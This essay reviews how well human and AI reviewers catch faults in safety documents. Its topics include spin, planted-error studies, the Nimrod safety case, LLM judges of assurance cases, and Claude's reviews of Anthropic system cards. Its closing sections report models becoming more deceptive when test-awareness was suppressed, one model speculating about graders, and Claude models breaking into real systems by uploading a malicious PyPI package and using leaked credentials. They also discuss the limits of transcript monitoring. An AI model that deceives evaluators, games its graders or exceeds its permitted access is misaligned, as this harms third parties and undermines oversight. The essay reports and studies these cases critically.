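Once differences in harshness are removed, half of the variation in scores is shared between reviewers. Cortes and Lawrence note that this is close to the 0.55 correlation they saw between the two committees' average scores. But averaging over three reviewers should cancel out much of the personal opinion and raise the correlation to 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) ≈ 0.75, so the committees agreed less than expected. One possible explanation is that reviewers on the same committee influence each other, which would make some of what looks like shared quality an opinion that the other committee didn't have.

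"Personal opinion" in this model includes both noise, such as the effect of a tired reviewer's mood, and knowledge, such as that of the only reviewer who has seen the same proof fail before. *Registered report protocol*, the plan for the Norwegian study of grant reviews, argues that some disagreement is desirable because reviewers bring different expertise. To separate the noise from the knowledge, researchers would have to ask the same people to review the same document again after they had forgotten it. That is awkward with humans but trivial with an AI reviewer, which can repeat the review with no memory of the first one.

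The industrial studies suggest that a third source, differences in definitions and standards, causes much of the disagreement. A regulator could settle in advance how much pipe to count, what "severe harm" means and how cautious to be. This would probably raise agreement more cheaply than hiring better experts, but the regulator's choices could still be wrong. If all seven teams had counted only 10 metres of a 1,000-metre pipe, they would have agreed more closely while leaving out most of the pipe.

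The right response to disagreement depends on its source. Averaging more opinions helps with noise. It is the wrong response when reviewers differ in expertise, because if only one in five notices that two tests share a faulty sensor model, the average verdict is still "accept". Someone has to check whether that reviewer's reason holds up. When reviewers apply different standards, whoever sets the standard has to settle the difference, because it can't be resolved by averaging or by studying the document further.

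Disagreement among human reviewers limits how closely even a perfect AI could match their scores. If a single reviewer's scores have a reliability of 0.34, the mean for journals, and the rest is random error, then a reviewer who knew the true quality of every document would correlate with that person at only √0.34 ≈ 0.58. An AI that correlated at 0.5 with one expert might therefore be nearly perfect, or it might have learned to copy the expert's mistakes, and we couldn't tell which from the correlation alone. Averaging the scores of three such experts raises their reliability to about 0.61 and the maximum correlation to about 0.78. But if the experts all tend to miss the same problems, averaging doesn't correct for that, and an AI that found those problems would score lower for it.

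## Are human reviewers swayed by presentation, and what do they miss?

Experts who agree about a document may all be responding to the same well-written summary, or all overlooking the same bad assumption. Comparing their verdicts won't show which, so researchers test reviewers by changing the document. A good reviewer's verdict should change when researchers add a serious fault, but not when they change only the framing (the wording, layout, tone or named source).

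### Same evidence, different framing

Medical researchers use the word "spin" for reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results warrant, for example by stressing a subgroup of patients when the trial failed on its main outcome. Clinicians are exposed to spin because they often read only abstracts and conclusions, according to *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* examined 93 reports of trials with no significant main result and found spin in the conclusions of 48% of their abstracts.

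Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles*, tested whether spin in an abstract changes readers' minds. They took abstracts of cancer trials that had failed on their main outcome, rewrote them without the spin, and randomly assigned each of 300 clinicians to read one version. Clinicians who read the spun version rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). They also rated the trial 0.59 points less rigorous, so some of them seem to have noticed a problem and still rated the treatment higher. The effect is small and its size is very uncertain. Removing the spin also removed some flattering secondary results, so the two versions differed in slightly more than wording.

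A famous name had a much larger effect. In *Nobel and Novice*, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked about 3,300 researchers to review an economics paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, one of his former PhD students. Smith had 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42, according to *Pandora's Box*. The invitations named Smith, Inoua or neither, and 38.5% of researchers agreed to review when they saw Smith's name, against 28.5% when they saw Inoua's. Because the names affected who volunteered, Huber and colleagues then took the reviewers who had agreed without seeing a name and randomly gave them a version of the paper naming Smith, Inoua or neither. Of those who saw Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw Inoua's.

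That result involved only one paper and one extremely famous author. A reviewer might also reasonably trust a laureate more on points that nobody can check from the paper. Weaker signals of status seem to matter much less. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review of abstracts*, more than 4,000 scientists rated abstracts that supposedly came from more or less prestigious countries and universities, and the study found only weak evidence of bias.

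Irrelevant mathematics can impress people too. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two published papers, one in anthropology and one in sociology. One of the abstracts had an added sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper. Of the participants with degrees in the humanities and social sciences, 62% rated the abstract with the equation higher, compared with 46% of those with degrees in maths and science. The participants were online volunteers with nothing at stake, but the difference makes sense if people who could tell that the equation was meaningless ignored it.

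Length has a similar effect, even on people judging work in their own field. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), by Goldberg and colleagues, describes a trial at NeurIPS, where 458 evaluators rated the quality of reviews that other people had written. The researchers padded ten reviews with useless explanation, which raised their average length from 268 words to 755. Evaluators scored the padded versions about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. This result matters for anyone who plans to have a human check an AI reviewer's output, because language models can produce any amount of padding. (Whether padding also impresses the models is a separate question.)

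Not every trial of this kind finds a bias. In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) suspected that reviewers cling to their first scores. They showed some of 108 researchers a flawed version of a paper and then a corrected one, while the others saw only the corrected version. The flawed version got lower scores, but both groups scored the corrected version about the same. A trial this small could easily have missed a small effect. It still suggests that reviewers respond to the evidence when someone points out exactly what has changed.

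### How many planted faults reviewers find

Baxt and colleagues (1998), in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in a fictitious report of a migraine drug trial and sent it to the reviewers of an emergency-medicine journal. About 200 reviewed it. On average they found roughly a third of the major errors, and 68% didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. Those who recommended rejection had found 39% of the major errors, those who wanted revisions 30%, and the 15 who recommended acceptance 17%.

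Schroter and colleagues (2008) got a similar result in *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect*. They put nine major and five minor errors into each of three trial reports and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each report, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, and they found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors.

These figures probably understate what the reviewers noticed. A reviewer who finds one fatal flaw has little reason to write down eight more, and reviews for the *BMJ* took just under two hours on average. Several reviewers together would also find more. If three reviewers each independently had a 29% chance of noticing any given major error, together they would find about 64% of them (1 − 0.71³). The real figure would be lower, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot.

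Training reviewers hasn't obviously helped. The training course that Schroter and colleagues tested had only a small effect. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials of training with 616 reviewers and found no effect on the quality of reviews, though the results varied a lot between trials.

A more specific prompt may work better. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* found that early-career researchers using a checklist tool were more accurate than journals' usual process at spotting missing information in trial reports. The usual process is not hard to improve on, since *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers caught only a fifth of such omissions. But it is much easier to notice that a report doesn't state how patients were assigned to groups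 than to notice that the stated method was biased. In Kelly's terms, the checklist helps with the third stage of a review, while the difficult faults are in the fourth.

All the planted errors were also ones a careful reader could have found in the text, but the worst error in a safety case may be a false statement that sounds plausible.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 an RAF reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Helmand in Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and reached a duct carrying very hot air. Possibly no component failed. The fuel valve and the duct were both working as designed, and the danger came from putting them so close together.

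This is the kind of hazard a safety case should catch, and the Nimrod had one. The defence company BAE Systems wrote the first two phases, a Ministry of Defence project team did the third, and another defence company, QinetiQ, acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, as Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, recounts. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* goes through what was wrong with it. The last column here is an inference from that account:

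| Claim in the safety case | The actual aircraft | Who or what could have corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | It had neither | The drawings, or a look inside |
| The hot-air duct was in use only while starting the engines | Crews used it throughout flight, to supply air conditioning | Any crew member |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some parts had none | An inspection |
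| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The fleet had about 30 such leaks in 1988, and one a fortnight by 2006 | Maintenance records |

A reviewer who accepted these four claims would have had little reason to worry about a fire. The reasoning from them is fairly good, and someone working through Kelly's first three stages at a desk might have passed the safety case. RAF crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base could have corrected at least two of the claims in minutes, but hardly any of them knew it existed.

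Other problems were visible in the reports. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the review's executive summary, in which Haddon-Cave says BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Fire from the hot-air duct (Hazard H73) was among them. Anyone who read the reports with moderate care should have asked about this, and software could have counted the open hazards.

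QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave found that BAE's managers gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that the job was complete, and deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards were still open. QinetiQ's representative was inadequately briefed and asked no searching questions. The company had also never clarified its role, and the ministry's team had failed to appoint an independent safety adviser properly. That team didn't read the reports carefully either, and later rated the duct hazard "Tolerable" on what Haddon-Cave considered a plainly inadequate basis. When Haddon-Cave published these findings, BAE responded that the cause of the accident would "never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

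Underlying all this, nearly everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they thought they were documenting something they already knew.

### Swayed by style, or never checking

Haddon-Cave thought BAE's chief airworthiness engineer cared most about delivering an "impressive-looking set of reports" on time, according to The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash*. In a later speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) complained that consultants made safety cases long to give them a "thud factor". He had seen argument diagrams several yards long, and warned of "a false comfort in complexity". He also cited a warning by Tim Kelly, who devised the review stages, that people are dazzled by coloured, hyperlinked diagrams. These are experienced people's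 observations rather than measurements, but they fit the experiments with padding and irrelevant equations fairly well.

The people who approved the Nimrod safety case without reading it may have felt they didn't need to because the reports were thick and the slide presentation was confident, but good prose can't have misled them. Being swayed by style and failing to test the evidence need different remedies. A regulator can make reviewers less swayed by style by capping the length of documents and requiring a plain format, but those rules wouldn't have revealed that the fire suppression system didn't exist. To find that out, somebody had to look at the aircraft, its drawings or its records.

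A reviewer can also be swayed by presentation without trusting a document's facts too readily, or the reverse. Someone immune to gloss could pass the Nimrod safety case by trusting its facts, while someone impressed by the diagrams might still visit the aircraft and find the gaps in the insulation. An AI reviewer that has only the document can't check it against the aircraft, however sceptical its instructions make it, so a test showing that it ignores style wouldn't show that it would catch factual errors.

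The second failing also occurs outside the RAF. In his speech, Haddon-Cave quoted a former railway inspector, who complained to the Ladbroke Grove rail crash inquiry that auditors "chase paper trails" and seldom ask whether the safety case itself is adequate. Pennington chaired an inquiry into a 2005 outbreak of *E. coli* in South Wales that infected 157 people, mostly schoolchildren, and killed one. The butcher responsible had a written food-safety plan containing false claims to quality awards and physically impossible cooling speeds for meat. Inspectors noticed neither. The cooling speeds are the more interesting error, because a reader who knew some physics could have caught them from the plan alone.

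### Faults in the reasoning of real safety cases

The Nimrod's safety case was unusually bad. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues examined three published safety arguments that were more ordinary. Two reviewers independently read each argument and marked reasoning they considered faulty, then agreed on a final list.

| Safety argument | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Final list |
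|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing all European airspace as one system | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

(One of reviewer A's three objections to the waste argument turned out to be a mistake.)

Most of the faults in the first argument involved evidence that didn't bear on the claim. For instance, the submitter claimed to have sufficient evidence that the design of flight-crew training was valid, but only one of the four supporting points was about validity. The others established that parts of the training programme had been specified. Both reviewers caught the fault in the third argument, where the submitter reasoned that the whole airspace would be safe if each region was, without considering what happens when a controller in one region hands an aircraft to the next.

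The two reviewers found few of the same faults, though they disagreed less on the first argument than the table suggests. That argument repeats one weak inference many times, and reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few. The third argument is a fairer comparison, and a method biologists use to count animals gives a rough estimate of how many faults both reviewers missed. Reviewer B found 4 of the 10 faults that A found. If B also found about 40% of all the faults, B's 8 imply a total of about 20 (8 / 0.4). The reviewers found 14 between them, which leaves about six that neither found. If the faults they both found were simply the most obvious ones, the true number missed is higher.

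The study by Greenwell and colleagues has several limits. It wasn't testing agreement, and its two reviewers weren't experts in air traffic or nuclear waste. The two airspace documents were preliminary versions, and the reviewers read only their diagrams, 11 pages in all. A fallacy in a document also doesn't show that the system is unsafe, because the missing evidence may exist somewhere else. Still, the reviewers had only some training in logic and found real gaps in documents from serious organisations.

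Greenwell and colleagues used this work to draw up a list of 33 fallacies for reviewers to look out for. One is the "verbose argument", which buries a weak claim in irrelevant material. They left out emotional appeals and deliberate deception because they assumed safety arguments don't contain any. That assumption looks too charitable after the Nimrod handover meetings, and it's a bad one to build into an AI reviewer that submitters have a commercial reason to fool.

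### The dispute over confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT and probably the best-known critic of safety cases, thinks the format itself is the problem. Her paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016) compares safety cases with other ways of certifying a system. Her main objection is confirmation bias. People who set out to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. Haddon-Cave similarly called military safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies. According to research cited in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015), it is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias.

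In a mailing-list thread, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), the safety researcher Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's view that a safety case draws the regulator into the submitter's way of thinking, when the regulator ought to be an adversary. Peter Ladkin, of Bielefeld University, replied by asking why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer from the same bias "in spades". A contributor to a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), rightly pointed out that a system may be safe even if the argument for its safety has many gaps. According to another message in that thread, safety case assessors work much like those in civil aerospace, some companies present the same case to both, and there is no sign of systematic bias. That is one person's experience, and bias is hard to see from inside a profession.

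Habli, Alexander and Hawkins concede more in a more formal defence of safety cases. They reject some of the criticisms as resting on false premises, such as the idea that developers only write safety cases at the end of a project, but accept that the risk of confirmation bias is credible. They add that the same questions apply to any safety activity, so critics have to show that the alternatives do better. Haddon-Cave, despite his scorn, also wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" when used properly. He proposed renaming them "Risk Cases", making them short, and having the people who operate the equipment help write them.

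Much of the disagreement would go away if both sides distinguished bias in writers from bias in reviewers. A submitter who wants approval will almost certainly write a one-sided document, but it's unclear whether that bias carries over to the reviewer. Nimrod doesn't settle this, because reviewers can't be swayed by a document they haven't read. An experiment could help by giving one group of reviewers the evidence arranged as an argument for safety and another group the same evidence arranged as a list of ways the system might fail, with the same planted faults in both. If Leveson is right, the second group should find more of the faults. Barrett and colleagues applied the same idea when they built counter-cases against Google DeepMind's safety case, but they had no comparison group, so their work can't show how much it helped.

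### From journals to safety documents

The percentages from medical journals shouldn't be applied directly to safety reviews. A journal reviewer spends a couple of hours on a paper, unpaid and usually alone, and can't contact the researchers directly. Barrett's team spent about four person-months on one safety case, and METR could ask Anthropic questions. With more time and access, a team ought to find far more than a third of the serious faults. But a safety case can be much longer than a trial report, and much of its evidence is in other documents.

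Some of these framing results probably apply to safety reviewers more than others. Spin had only a small effect on clinicians, who saw just an abstract, and a reviewer with the full evidence has a better chance of correcting for it. The nonsense-equation result is more worrying, because the final decision about a dangerous system often belongs to a board or a minister who can't follow the probability calculations. Even with good technical staff, they are in the same position as Eriksson's humanities graduates.

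Reputation may be harder to deal with than either, because a regulator always knows who built the reactor or the model, whereas a journal can hide an author's name. A good record is also partly real evidence, while a name on an economics paper mostly isn't. The Nimrod's 30 years in service influenced its reviewers much as Vernon Smith's name influenced his, but the record they relied on also included decades of fuel leaks.

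## What happened when AI models reviewed safety documents?

The experiments with planted faults and misleading framing all tested people. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four language models review four assurance cases, which are arguments that a system has some required property. Safety cases are the most familiar kind, but one of these four was about security.

The four included cases for a pump that lets hospital patients give themselves painkillers, the part of Baidu's self-driving software that predicts trajectories, and an instant-messaging server. The cases in the study were short, with between 24 and 76 elements (claims, pieces of evidence and so on), whereas the safety case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents. The researchers converted the diagrams into structured text so that the models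 could read them.

Each model reviewed one case at a time against one of Kelly's four stages: understanding the argument, checking its form, checking that a reader can follow every step, and attacking it. Yu and colleagues used three kinds of prompt. The simplest only described the stage. Another added step-by-step instructions for listing each problem, explaining it and suggesting a fix. The most detailed also included a worked example of a human review. Yu and colleagues ran every prompt five times because a model's answers vary, which produced 960 reviews (4 cases × 4 stages × 4 models × 3 prompts × 5 runs).

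The models scored each case from 1 (no faults) to 5 (full of errors), and nearly all the scores were near the middle. Averaged over cases and runs, they ranged only from 2.5 to 3.75. DeepSeek-R1 was the harshest. The middling scores may be justified even though human experts wrote all the cases, because at least two of the cases had real defects, such as unsupported claims.

### Agreement near chance, and what it means

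Yu and colleagues measured agreement between the four models with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two reviewers. They calculated it for each combination of criterion and prompt. Nine of the twelve values were negative, which means less agreement than chance would give, and the highest was 0.15. The mean for human journal reviewers was also low, at 0.17.

These numbers look very poor, but kappa can be this low even when reviewers often agree. One reason is that bunched scores raise the agreement expected by chance, as a high acceptance rate does. If two reviewers each give a 3 to 80% of documents, a 2 to 10% and a 4 to 10%, they would match on 66% by chance, so an actual match of 70% gives a kappa of only about 0.12.

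Fleiss' kappa can fall below zero when some models score more harshly than others. It treats a 3 and a 4 as a complete disagreement, just like a 1 and a 5, and chance agreement is calculated from all the models' pooled scores. If three models gave every case a 3 and a fourth gave every case a 4, only three of the six pairs of models would match on each case, so observed agreement would be 0.5. The pooled scores would be 75% threes and 25% fours, so chance agreement would be 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, and kappa would be (0.5 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) ≈ −0.33. DeepSeek-R1's higher averages fit this pattern, so differences in harshness may explain some of the negative values.

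The low kappas therefore don't show that the models were scoring at random. But they give a regulator no reason to trust a score of 3, since another model might well have given the same case a 2 or a 4. Four cases of roughly similar quality are a poor test of whether reviewers can tell good cases from bad ones. A better test would include both sound and badly flawed cases, to see whether every model ranked the flawed ones lower. The five runs could also have shown how consistently each model scored the same case, but the published scores are averages over the runs.

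### Judging reviews without an answer key

For most faults, Yu and colleagues couldn't count how many the models found or how many of the reported ones were real, because no public set of assurance cases comes with an agreed list of faults. They attribute the lack of such a set to commercial secrecy and security.

The researchers rated the AI reviews from 1 (best) to 5 for how informative, coherent and useful they were. "Coherent" mostly meant free of invented content. Two of the researchers rated a sample separately and met several times to agree on guidelines, then one of them rated all 960 reviews. The study therefore didn't measure whether a second person would have given similar ratings. If the rater overlooked a fault, they also couldn't mark a model down for overlooking it. The rater had also helped design the method, so they were not an ideal judge of it.

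With those reservations, the usefulness ratings are still informative about which parts of the job suited the models. These are the averages with the fullest prompt, where 1 is "totally useful" and 5 is "not useful":

| Model | Understanding | Form | Expressive sufficiency | Criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.80 | 1.90 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.05 | 2.35 | 3.75 | 3.15 |
| GPT-4o | 3.15 | 2.55 | 3.45 | 3.35 |
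| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.90 | 3.55 |

Three of the models were clearly most useful for checking form, and the rater found their criticism of the argument only moderately useful. The prompt also mattered a lot. GPT-4o's criticism improved from 4.55, close to useless, with the plain prompt to 3.35 with the fullest one. Two agencies using the same model could get quite different reviews if one wrote better instructions.

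The pump and server cases happened to contain a few known faults that could be used to check the models' reviews. Both cases used the same label for more than one element, which the notation forbids, and the server case had unsupported claims because material had been cut to save space. In one review, GPT-4.1 listed all five duplicated labels in the pump case. But as a group, the models reliably found only about half of the duplicates, and all four sometimes missed claims that were marked as unfinished. A short program would find every duplicate every time, so it seems sensible to use ordinary software for this kind of check and keep language models for questions that need judgement.

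The duplicate labels also caused a false alarm. The pump case has two claims labelled G3, one that the designers have dealt with the danger of giving too much painkiller and the other that they have done the same for giving too little. Only the overdose claim lacked support. DeepSeek-R1 spotted this and suggested adding test results or a hazard analysis, as a good reviewer would. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrongly reported that both claims were unsupported.

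Other false alarms were mostly the fault of the set-up. The models often complained about documents that a case cited but that they hadn't been given. Yu and colleagues counted these complaints against the models, since a professional would have the documents. But a reviewer who can't open a cited test report ought to mention it. Supplying the documents would easily fix the problem.

One of DeepSeek-R1's objections to the Baidu case shows why criticism is difficult to grade. The submitter used one set of operational testing logs to support two claims, and the model objected that the logs might not cover both design and operation. The objection is reasonable, but a reviewer could raise it against almost any evidence used twice. The model had no way to tell whether the logs did cover both, so someone still has to check them.

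Earlier studies of AI-generated defeaters have much the same limits. Yu and colleagues' summary says these studies all used OpenAI's GPT models and mostly relied on ratings of qualities such as usefulness, coherence and "reasonability". One team sorted the models' defeaters into types, and another gave GPT-4 Turbo formal rules describing how the parts of an argument connect. In 2025 Graydon and Lehman reviewed work of this kind and concluded that it wasn't yet enough to establish whether language models can do these tasks.

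The models in Yu's study date from May 2024 to the first half of 2025, and today's are far better at long technical work, so the study's scores don't show how well a current model would do. I expect the duplicate-label mistakes have become rare. The missing answer key is a more lasting problem, because better models write more convincing objections, which makes it harder to grade the objections by how useful they seem.

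### Claude's reviews of Anthropic's system cards

Since April 2026, Anthropic has had one of its Claude models review the alignment section of its system cards before publication, and has printed each review in the card. A system card is a long report on a model's abilities and risks, which Anthropic publishes with each major model. The alignment section covers whether the model behaves as its developers intend.

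The first card to include such a review was for Claude Opus 4.7. The reviewer was Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had announced nine days earlier and decided not to release generally. *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* (2026) reports that the reviewer read a near-final draft and had access to relevant discussions on Slack, the company's internal chat system. Anthropic told the reviewer that the section should be "a broadly accurate summary" of the company's internal investigations, then asked whether the draft misrepresented anything important, left out important concerns or otherwise fell short.

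Mythos Preview concluded that the section it reviewed was a fair summary and disclosed the three issues that had worried staff most. One of these was that the model became more deceptive when researchers suppressed its internal sense that it was being tested. The increase was modest but larger than in earlier models. The review also criticized some summary points for being milder than the detailed text beneath them. Its other criticisms were that staff had written the assessment under time pressure, hadn't fully explained the results on test awareness, and had less evidence from internal use than for some earlier models. Anthropic broadly agreed, according to allthings.how.

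Later cards repeated the exercise with nearly the same instruction. The main results so far are:

| Model under review | Reviewer | Verdict | Main criticisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview | Fair summary | Mild summary points, open questions, thin evidence from internal use |
| Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Broadly accurate and candid | No test of a central conclusion, one pattern split between two sections, one claim in need of checking |
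| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Honest account | No history of problems fixed in development, some details withheld, no reasons for known trade-offs |
| Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Honest and often self-critical | Nothing on managing other AI agents, overconfidence understated, inconsistencies between sections |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, has a review section as well.

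The best criticism is in the Opus 4.8 review. During training, Opus 4.8 had increasingly speculated about how graders would score its answers. The draft concluded that this hadn't affected its outward behaviour. Mythos Preview pointed out that no test had been designed specifically to detect a model gaming its training, so the lack of bad results was weak evidence. This is an undercutting defeater of the kind Kelly's fourth stage calls for, and it challenges the section's main claim. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements, but published the card without them.

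The review of the Opus 5 section may have led to bigger changes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model includes a review by Mythos 5, which found that the draft understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later took them back. The review ends by saying that Anthropic revised the draft in response, but that sentence is part of the text the reviewer proposed for publication, so it is hard to know exactly what changed. The published section does list overconfident claims, "often followed by theatrical retractions", first among staff complaints. Anthropic also promised to develop new measures of overconfidence and to study how its models manage other agents.

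The AI reviewer can find real gaps, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the criticisms. Anthropic calls the reviews "an experimental source of additional assurance", which is about right for a tool that finds faults.

### What these reviews can show

Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Anthropic asked Mythos Preview whether the draft card matched the company's internal investigations, and did not clearly invite it to give its own opinion of the model. An outsider might still read "broadly accurate and candid" to mean that the model is as safe as the card claims. If staff had all made the same mistake, a draft that faithfully repeated it would have passed.

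Checking a report against internal discussions is still worth doing, because outside readers can't see Anthropic's Slack channels and the company has obvious reasons not to open them. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, defended the method in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. He argued that when a company judges a messy question in its own favour, outsiders have to trust that commercial pressure didn't affect its judgement. If it instead publishes the answer a well-understood model gave after reading the private evidence, they only have to trust that it didn't lie about the answer. I find this fairly convincing for a question about faithfulness, provided outsiders also know what material the model saw and how many times the company asked it.

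All four verdicts in the table are favourable, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how bad a draft would have to be to get an unfavourable one. The drafts may all have been good, or the reviewer might approve nearly anything a sensible company would write. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris suggested making the summary unreasonable to various degrees and seeing when the verdict changes. This is the planted-fault experiment again, and Anthropic could do it in an afternoon with drafts it already has, starting by removing the paragraph about deception from the Opus 4.7 section.

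The reviewer has also made odd mistakes. When Anthropic first asked Mythos Preview to review the Opus 4.8 section, it found its own Opus 4.7 review in the company's records and produced something very similar. Anthropic had to tell it to avoid discussions of earlier reviews. If an AI reviewer can look up its past reviews, it loses the advantage of not remembering them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes a review by another model, Mythos Preview. The review referred to "my alignment properties", although the section was about Mythos 5, confusing the independent reviewer with the model under review. Anthropic corrected this in a note, and also thought the review's tone was slightly warmer than the reviewer's own list of possible concerns justified. The card prints the review but not the list, so readers can't compare the two.

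Part of the explanation may be that Anthropic asked the reviewer to write something suitable for publication. It told the reviewer not to reveal commercially sensitive information, draw attention to ways of misusing the model or make claims the company couldn't stand behind, but said it otherwise wanted to be as transparent as possible. These limits are reasonable for a public document, but they make the published review a negotiated summary of what the model found, a bit like an auditor's final letter after discussing the draft with the client.

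Anthropic trained the reviewer, Mythos Preview, which may share the blind spots of the model under review because both are from the same family. This could be true even though Mythos Preview scored transcripts only slightly higher (less than 0.2 points out of 10) when told Claude had written them, according to *Section 4b*, a summary of its system card. In the Mythos 5 assessment, Mythos Preview also scored the results of the main behavioural tests and later reviewed the section that reported them. If it had misjudged some bad behaviour as harmless when scoring, it would have had little reason to object to the write-up.

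The review also covers only one section. On 25 June, about two weeks after the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card came out, Anthropic (2026) corrected the card's executive summary, which had called alignment risk "low" when the risk section called it "very low". The reviewer wasn't responsible for either passage. An AI checking the whole card for contradictions would probably have caught the mismatch. This kind of checking is tedious, and people do it badly at the end of a 300-page document.

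An outside review of the same card, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, compares it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google on how transparent each is and how much a reader could verify. Mythos Preview could see the private discussions, while Simula's researchers could choose their own question. Mowshowitz proposes combining these advantages by letting selected outsiders question a Claude model that has internal access, with monitoring to protect trade secrets. That would be a much stronger test than the current reviews, though Anthropic would still control which records the model could search.

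### AI tools at regulators

Government agencies have started using language models on safety submissions too, but much less is public about how well they work. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether drugs are safe enough to sell, launched an assistant called Elsa for its staff in June 2025. The agency announced that staff would use it to speed up reviews of clinical trial plans, summarise reports of side effects and compare drug labels. The announcement gave no accuracy figures. The following month, CNN reported that employees had seen Elsa invent studies and misdescribe real ones.

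An omission is worse than an invented study because it is harder to detect. A careful employee can expose an invented study by looking up the reference, but if a summary of 200 side-effect reports leaves out the three that matter, the reader can't tell from the summary that anything is missing. To know how often that happens, the agency would need to compare a sample of the summaries with the original reports.

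AI is also helping people write nuclear licensing documents. In July 2025, Microsoft and Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, announced a project that uses AI to assemble the engineering and safety reports for licence applications, with people checking the results. Tools like this could easily increase the amount of text regulators receive, which would give them a stronger reason to use AI to read it, whether or not anyone had measured how well that works.

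### Reading a report and checking its evidence

On 30 July 2026, seven weeks after publishing Mythos Preview's favourable review of the Mythos 5 section, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models, including Mythos 5, had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to their prompts, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

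The company regularly runs these tests before release. Even so, Anthropic concluded in a later assessment that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. A reviewer that compares a draft with staff discussions can't report a problem the staff haven't noticed. In September, the company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty these incidents had created.

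To find the incidents, Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff found those transcripts in August while assembling records that METR, an outside organization, had requested. They contained a fourth incident, from January.

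Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first searched them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed all of those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious.

No human panel could review all the flagged transcripts, since even at five minutes each the job would take one person roughly 400 working years. Without an AI reviewer, nobody would read them, so the relevant comparison is with no review, not with a careful expert. The AI reviewer also does the kind of checking that was missing from the Nimrod case.

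The scan found all four known incidents, which is somewhat reassuring, but four is a small sample. A scan that caught only half of such incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they don't show how well the scan would find a very different kind of incident. And if a model had reached the internet without leaving one of the signs the first stage looked for, its transcript would have stayed among the 472 million that were never passed to Claude. Anthropic could test the first stage by having Claude read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts, and the second by planting some altered transcripts among the flagged ones.

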